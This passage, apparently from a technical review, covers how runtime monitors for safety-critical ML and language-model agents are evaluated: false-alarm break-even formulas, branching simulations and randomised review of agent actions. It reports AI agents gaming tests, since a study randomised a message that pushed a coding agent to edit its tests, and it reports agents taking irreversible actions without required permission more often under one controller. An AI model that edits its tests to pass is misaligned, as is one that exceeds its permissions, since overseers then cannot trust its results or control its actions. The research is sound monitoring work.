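*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applied the image-by-image version to a network that locates the runway during landing. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. On 20.2% of the images, the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or detected one that wasn't there.

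They combined three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the approved approach. The second, an OOD detector, flags images whose brightness, saturation, amount of edge detail or entropy (how varied the pixel values are) was rare in training. The third checks for unusual patterns in the network's internal features. The last column of the table is calculated from the published SG and AC.

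| Monitor | SG | RH | AC | Share of rejected images with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| Approach check | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD detector | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Internal features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

About 20% of images rejected at random would contain an error, so the OOD detector was barely better than chance at finding errors on these images. Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected more than three correctly processed images for each error they caught. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

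The OOD detector looked far better on corrupted images. With a medium level of defocus blur, the network was wrong on 42.1% of images, and the detector achieved a perfect safety score, with an SG of 0.421 and an RH of zero. But its AC was 0.579, which means it had rejected every image, so the landing system would never provide an answer.

These scores count each rejected error as a hazard removed, but the study doesn't simulate what the aircraft does next. The landing approach that Dario and colleagues consider ends about 150 metres from the runway, where few safe options may remain. Fallback-Safe MPC has a fallback plan ready at every step, but a monitor that only rejects images doesn't guarantee that such a plan exists.

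### The same detector with and without a response

The response to an alarm can also change how well the detector performs. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of a simulated robot's camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced the number of successful runs from 57 to 17 out of 100. They trained a simple classifier on the robot model's internal activations to recognise the moments shortly before a failure. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.972 when its alarms had no effect on the robot. The AUROC fell to 0.815 when each alarm made the robot pause for three steps, and to 0.740 when each alarm made it repeat its last action.

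This comes close to the comparison that the lander benchmark lacked, because the detector, the fault and the starting positions were the same with and without active alarms. But it probably overstates the effect of the response. The classifier's training and test runs shared starting positions, so with the alarms disconnected, the test may largely have repeated the training runs. A pause takes the robot into situations that are new to the classifier, and losing that overlap may explain some of the fall in AUROC. Mahato and Ren describe the response tests as exploratory and used only one random seed.

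The high AUROC also didn't make the alarms usable. The same classifier raised an average of 3.3 warnings per run on runs without the rectangle, even though Mahato and Ren had set its threshold on those runs.

### Restarting the robot from the moment of the alarm

A simulator can supply the missing outcome directly if a tester can return it to an earlier moment. *RESCUE* does this for robot arms that perform tabletop tasks under the control of large vision-language-action models:

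1. Run the robot normally, and save the complete state of the simulator and the controller every eight or ten steps.
2. Restore a saved state and let the robot continue.
3. Restore the same state again, but first run a short scripted recovery. The script freezes the arm, in some cases lowers it and opens the gripper, then pulls it back and returns control to the model.
4. Repeat each option several times with small random disturbances to the arm's movements, and count how often the robot completes the task before the original limit of 220 steps.

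The researchers made 1,562 ordinary runs, of which 262 failed. They restarted 10,083 saved states from these runs and ran 128,340 branches. As a check, they replayed 3,000 saved states with the original random seeds, and the robot's joints followed the recorded path exactly every time. A stricter check exposed an error in how the restarts recreated noisy sensor data, which they corrected before rerunning the affected branches. Without such checks, a difference between two branches could be caused by the restart rather than the response.

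The main result of the branching is the *recoverability horizon*, the last moment at which some available response still has a good chance of success. If $Q(s_t,a)$ is the probability of completing the task in the remaining time from saved state $s_t$ with response $a$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of available responses, then

$$H_\tau = \max\Big\{t : \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} Q(s_t,a) \ge \tau\Big\}.$$

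The researchers mostly used $\tau = 0.5$. They replaced the observed success rate with a more cautious estimate to guard against a few lucky branches, so a state with 16 branches needs at least ten successes to count as recoverable.

One controller, OpenVLA-OFT, failed 66 times on a set of tasks with altered conditions. When the only option was to continue, 14 of these failures had a recoverable moment. Adding the scripted recovery as a second option raised that number to 34 and moved the median horizon from step 44 to step 64. In the other 32 failures, neither option met the criterion at any saved moment, so even an immediate alarm probably would not have helped with only these two responses available.

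The script did not help another controller, π0.5, for which 25 of 55 failures had a recoverable moment whether the robot continued or ran the script. The researchers also weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding random errors to its actions, and there the script reduced the number of failures with a recoverable moment. The number fell from 50 to 43 of 51 failures in one weakened set and from 51 to 41 of 87 in the other. A developer who adds a plausible fallback without testing it can therefore make the robot worse.

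Alarms often came after the horizon. Slow processing made some alarms late on the Duckiebot, but a robot arm's alarm can be late even with instant processing if the block has already fallen out of reach. When continuing was the only option, every monitor in *RESCUE* raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the cases that had both an alarm and a horizon. An alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, because the horizon falls early in many of these runs.

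Acting on alarms can still improve performance. *CheckVLA* (2026) links a monitor to a repair that rewrites the rest of the robot's planned actions. Success under disturbed conditions rose from 28.6% to 47.6%, with a reported harm rate of 2.8%.

### How many false alarms a response can afford

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the attempt, reset the robot and start again. *RESCUE* calculates when this is worthwhile by expressing all penalties in resets. Each step of robot time counts as $c$ resets, with $c$ chosen so that a typical successful run counts as 0.1 resets.

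Start with the benefit. A failed attempt ends in a reset whether or not the monitor raises an alarm, so an alarm saves only the time that the robot would have wasted. Let:

- $p$ be the share of attempts that fail
- $d$ be the share of failures in which the monitor raises an alarm
- $T_f$ be the average length of those failures if nothing stops them
- $t_d$ be the average time of the alarm in those failures.

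The average saving per attempt is then $p\,d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)$.

A false alarm costs more, because it ends an attempt that would have succeeded. The robot needs a reset and then has to complete the task from the beginning. Let $f$ be the share of otherwise successful attempts that the monitor stops, $t_{\mathrm{fa}}$ the average time of those false alarms and $\bar{T}_s$ the average length that the stopped attempts would have had. The reset, minus the robot time saved by stopping early, costs

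$$\Delta = 1 + c\,(t_{\mathrm{fa}} - \bar{T}_s).$$

Completing the task afterwards costs a further $C_{\mathrm{never}}$, the expected cost of completing a task without a monitor. (At the break-even point, completing it with the monitor costs the same.) The average loss per attempt is therefore $(1-p)\,f\,(\Delta + C_{\mathrm{never}})$. Setting the loss equal to the saving gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

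$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f-t_d)}{\Delta + C_{\mathrm{never}}}.$$

Suppose one attempt in ten fails, the monitor detects every failure, each detection saves time worth 0.3 resets, and the denominator is 1.2. Then $f^*$ is (0.1/0.9) × 0.3/1.2, or 2.8%. If the monitor stops more than 2.8% of good attempts, the robot would do better without it.

The break-even false-alarm rates were even lower for the real monitors. One simple monitor raises an alarm when the arm has stopped making progress. OpenVLA-OFT failed on 13.7% of attempts. The monitor detected 87.9% of these failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, which gives a break-even rate of 1.01%. A detector that identified every failure immediately would have broken even at about 3%. The researchers had set the monitor's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and on new runs the rate was 7.25%. Using the monitor therefore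 required 0.08 more resets per completed task than never intervening.

Common metrics mostly failed to reveal this. The researchers tested 15 combinations of a monitor and an evaluation set against five criteria based on detection or timing, three of them versions of the AUROC. The monitors passed 61 of these 75 tests. When the researchers tested whether acting on the alarms cost less than never intervening, none of the 15 combinations passed.

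Part of the disagreement comes from run length. Every failed run lasted the full 220 steps, so a monitor that only counted steps would have an AUROC of 1. When the researchers used only the early part of each run, the progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637. Elapsed time also inflated scores in the lander benchmark.

The result of 0 out of 15 also doesn't rule out a small real benefit, because a monitor passed only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay on the favourable side. The test can be passed, since a decoy monitor with access to the outcome passed on all four evaluation sets. One of the real monitors also reduced the average cost in three of six tests on the weakened controller, where failures were more common.

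Sending alarms to the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still no monitor had a statistically clear benefit for the two main controllers. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, the thresholds in five of eight set-ups raised no alarms on new runs.

### When failures do damage

All 262 failures in *RESCUE* were timeouts in which the robot broke nothing. An alarm could save at most 220 steps of robot time, which is much less time than a reset takes. An alarm could be far more valuable in a vehicle about to hit someone.

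The formula can be extended to cover damage. This extension is a separate calculation, not a result from *RESCUE*. Suppose each failure that the monitor doesn't stop also does damage worth $h$ resets, and that every alarm on a failure comes in time to prevent the damage. A detected failure now saves $c(T_f-t_d)+h$. Without a monitor, there are on average $p/(1-p)$ failures for each completed task, so $C_{\mathrm{never}}$ rises by $hp/(1-p)$. The break-even rate becomes

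$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,\big[c\,(T_f-t_d)+h\big]}{\Delta + C_{\mathrm{never}} + \dfrac{hp}{1-p}},$$

where $C_{\mathrm{never}}$ is the old value without damage. In the earlier example, damage worth 10 resets raises the saving from 0.3 to 10.3 and $C_{\mathrm{never}}$ by 1.11. The break-even rate is then (0.1/0.9) × 10.3/2.31, or about 50%.

| Damage per unstopped failure (resets) | Break-even false-alarm rate |
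|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 91% |

A monitor that wastes time on a tabletop can thus be well worth having on a road. With its measured detection rate, alarm times and false-alarm rate of 7.25%, the progress monitor in *RESCUE* would break even if each unstopped failure did damage equivalent to only about 0.6 resets. This again assumes that the alarms come before the damage, which is doubtful because the monitor typically reacts more than halfway through the run.

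The table also assumes that stopping is harmless. If every stop in the example did damage worth 5 resets, as a sudden stop on a motorway might, the break-even rate for failures worth 10 resets would fall from 50% to about 8%. A developer therefore needs to estimate the harm from the response as well as from the failure.

*RESCUE* reports several limits on its results. It tested two controllers and four families of monitors, all in simulation, and real hardware would add damage, delays and more complicated contact between objects. The researchers chose the costs and random disturbances instead of measuring them in use. The tasks are variants of only ten basic ones, so the confidence intervals may be too narrow. The horizon also depends on the time limit, and 29 of 55 failures changed category when each π0.5 restart got a new time allowance instead of what remained of the old one.

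### Agents that do worse with more help

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments on language-model agents in *The Intervention Paradox*. A second model predicted whether an agent would fail and, if so, either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks, but acting on its predictions reduced one agent's success rate from 64% to 38% on a question-answering benchmark.

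The explanation is again a balance between two kinds of outcome. If the intervention rescues a share $r$ of the tasks that would have failed and spoils a share $q$ of those that would have succeeded, it helps only when

$$p > \frac{q}{q+r}.$$

Vasudev and colleagues propose estimating these shares by running 50 tasks with and without the intervention. In a pilot with one agent on simulated household tasks, the intervention rescued about 12% of failures and spoiled about 56% of successes, so it would help only if more than 82% of tasks failed without it. About 89% did, and in the full test of 202 tasks, the best-supported version raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. A pilot this small can identify an intervention that does severe harm. But it can't precisely measure $q$, the share of successes spoiled, because at a success rate of about 11%, one pass through 50 tasks yields only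 five or six successes.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, used branching to train a controller that decides when to override an agent. The agent carries out tasks on a simulated phone, and at each decision point it can ask the user a question, look something up, or make a reversible or irreversible change. Liu and colleagues saved 1,036 decision points, tried every permitted kind of action at each, and let the agent finish the task on its own after each action. They then trained the controller on the 3,115 outcomes.

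When the controller intervened throughout each task, it controlled 93% of decisions and the agent's score fell by 0.071 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Liu and colleagues then added a stopping rule, under which the controller hands the task back to the agent once it has chosen the same kind of action three times in a row. The share of controlled decisions fell to 23%, and the score rose to 0.034 above that of the agent alone.

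The training data can explain the difference. Each branch contains one intervention, and then the agent continues alone. A controller that intervenes repeatedly takes the agent into situations that the branches don't cover. Driving models trained on recordings of humans have the same problem. On unfamiliar types of task, the benefit shrank steadily as Liu and colleagues let the controller make more repeated choices before returning control to the agent. When they allowed five repeats, the average effect was slightly negative.

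The improvement is uncertain and does not extend to safety. For two of the three agents tested on unfamiliar types of task, the confidence interval that allows for differences between task types includes zero. Liu and colleagues found that irreversible actions without the required permission became more common in every stopping-rule test for which they report them. They also didn't show that the trained controller beats a fixed schedule that intervenes about as often.

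Individual branches can be unreliable too. Liu and colleagues ran each action once, and when they repeated the process three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. In two simulated environments, *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) compared intervening with letting an agent continue. Repeating both actions five times changed which was better at only 4.2% and 8.3% of decision points, mostly where the two were nearly equal. Testers should therefore repeat some branches before trusting labels from single runs.

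### Choosing the response at random

Branching needs an environment that the tester can copy and restart. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) instead randomise interventions during ordinary runs. Their main test uses a customer-service agent in a simulated online shop. Each time the agent is about to use a tool, for example to cancel an order, a coin toss determines whether a stronger model reviews the request first. The reviewer can approve the request, replace it or ask the customer for more information.

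Tossing a coin to decide which requests are reviewed matters because ordinary logs mix the effect of a review with the reason for it. Suppose half of the requests are difficult, and review raises their success rate from 40% to 60%. The easy requests succeed 90% of the time with or without review. If an alarm triggers a review for exactly the difficult requests, the log shows 60% success with review and 90% without, so review looks harmful although it helps. If a coin toss decides instead, the reviewed and unreviewed groups contain the same mix of requests. Their success rates are 75% and 65%, and the difference of 10 points is the true average effect of review.

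Evaluating a complete rule, such as "review every cancellation and nothing else", is harder because a run contains many decisions. A tester could use only the runs in which every coin toss happened to agree with the rule. But with ten decisions per run, only one run in 1,024 would qualify, or about two of the 2,280 that Sawarni and colleagues collected. They therefore use all the runs and correct each outcome for the decisions where the coin toss and the rule disagree:

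$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,Y + \sum_t \big(\pi(H_t) - A_t\big)\, b(H_t)\Big].$$

$V(\pi)$ is the expected result under the new rule $\pi$, and $Y$ is the result of the run, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. $H_t$ is everything recorded up to decision $t$. $A_t$ is 1 if a review took place and 0 if not, and $\pi(H_t)$ is 1 if the rule calls for one and 0 if not. $b(H_t)$ is the estimated effect of a review at that point, assuming that later decisions follow the rule. The formula adds this effect when the rule calls for a review that didn't happen and subtracts it when a review happened that the rule doesn't call for.

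Sawarni and colleagues checked these predictions for nine rules, each of which triggers review of one category of request. They ran the agent live 456 times under each rule, which took more than 4,000 runs for just nine rules. All nine improved on never reviewing in both the predictions and the live runs, and the 95% confidence intervals from the two methods overlapped for every rule. For eight of the nine rules, the live result lay inside the predicted interval. This is good evidence that logs can predict the effect of a new intervention rule.

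The method has two main requirements. First, every choice the new rule might make must have had some chance of happening in the logged runs, and the tester must know that chance. The audits of accepted inputs described earlier depend on the same condition. Second, the model that estimates $b(H_t)$ must be adequate. Randomisation alone is enough to estimate the average effect of one review when later reviews remain random, but predictions for a complete rule also depend on the model. Sawarni and colleagues built theirs from hand-chosen features and tested it with small language models on established benchmarks.

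Unlike branching, randomisation doesn't need a simulator, so in principle a developer could use it on real vehicles. But it would sometimes make a vehicle ignore a correct alarm or brake for no reason. In a simulated shop, a bad outcome harms nobody. Sawarni and colleagues could even randomise a harmful intervention, a message that encouraged a coding agent to break the rules by editing its tests. The message raised the rate of detected violations by about 9 percentage points when the agent had one attempt left, compared with about 3 after the first failed attempt.

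Lowering the probability of ignoring an alarm reduces the danger but yields less data on ignored alarms. If a vehicle ignores one alarm in 100, its developer needs about 5,000 alarms to observe 50 ignored ones. The developer could have the vehicle always act on the alarms that are most dangerous to ignore, but the logs would then not show what happens when it ignores them. For those alarms, restarting a simulation is the safer way to find out, if the simulator reproduces the hazard realistically.
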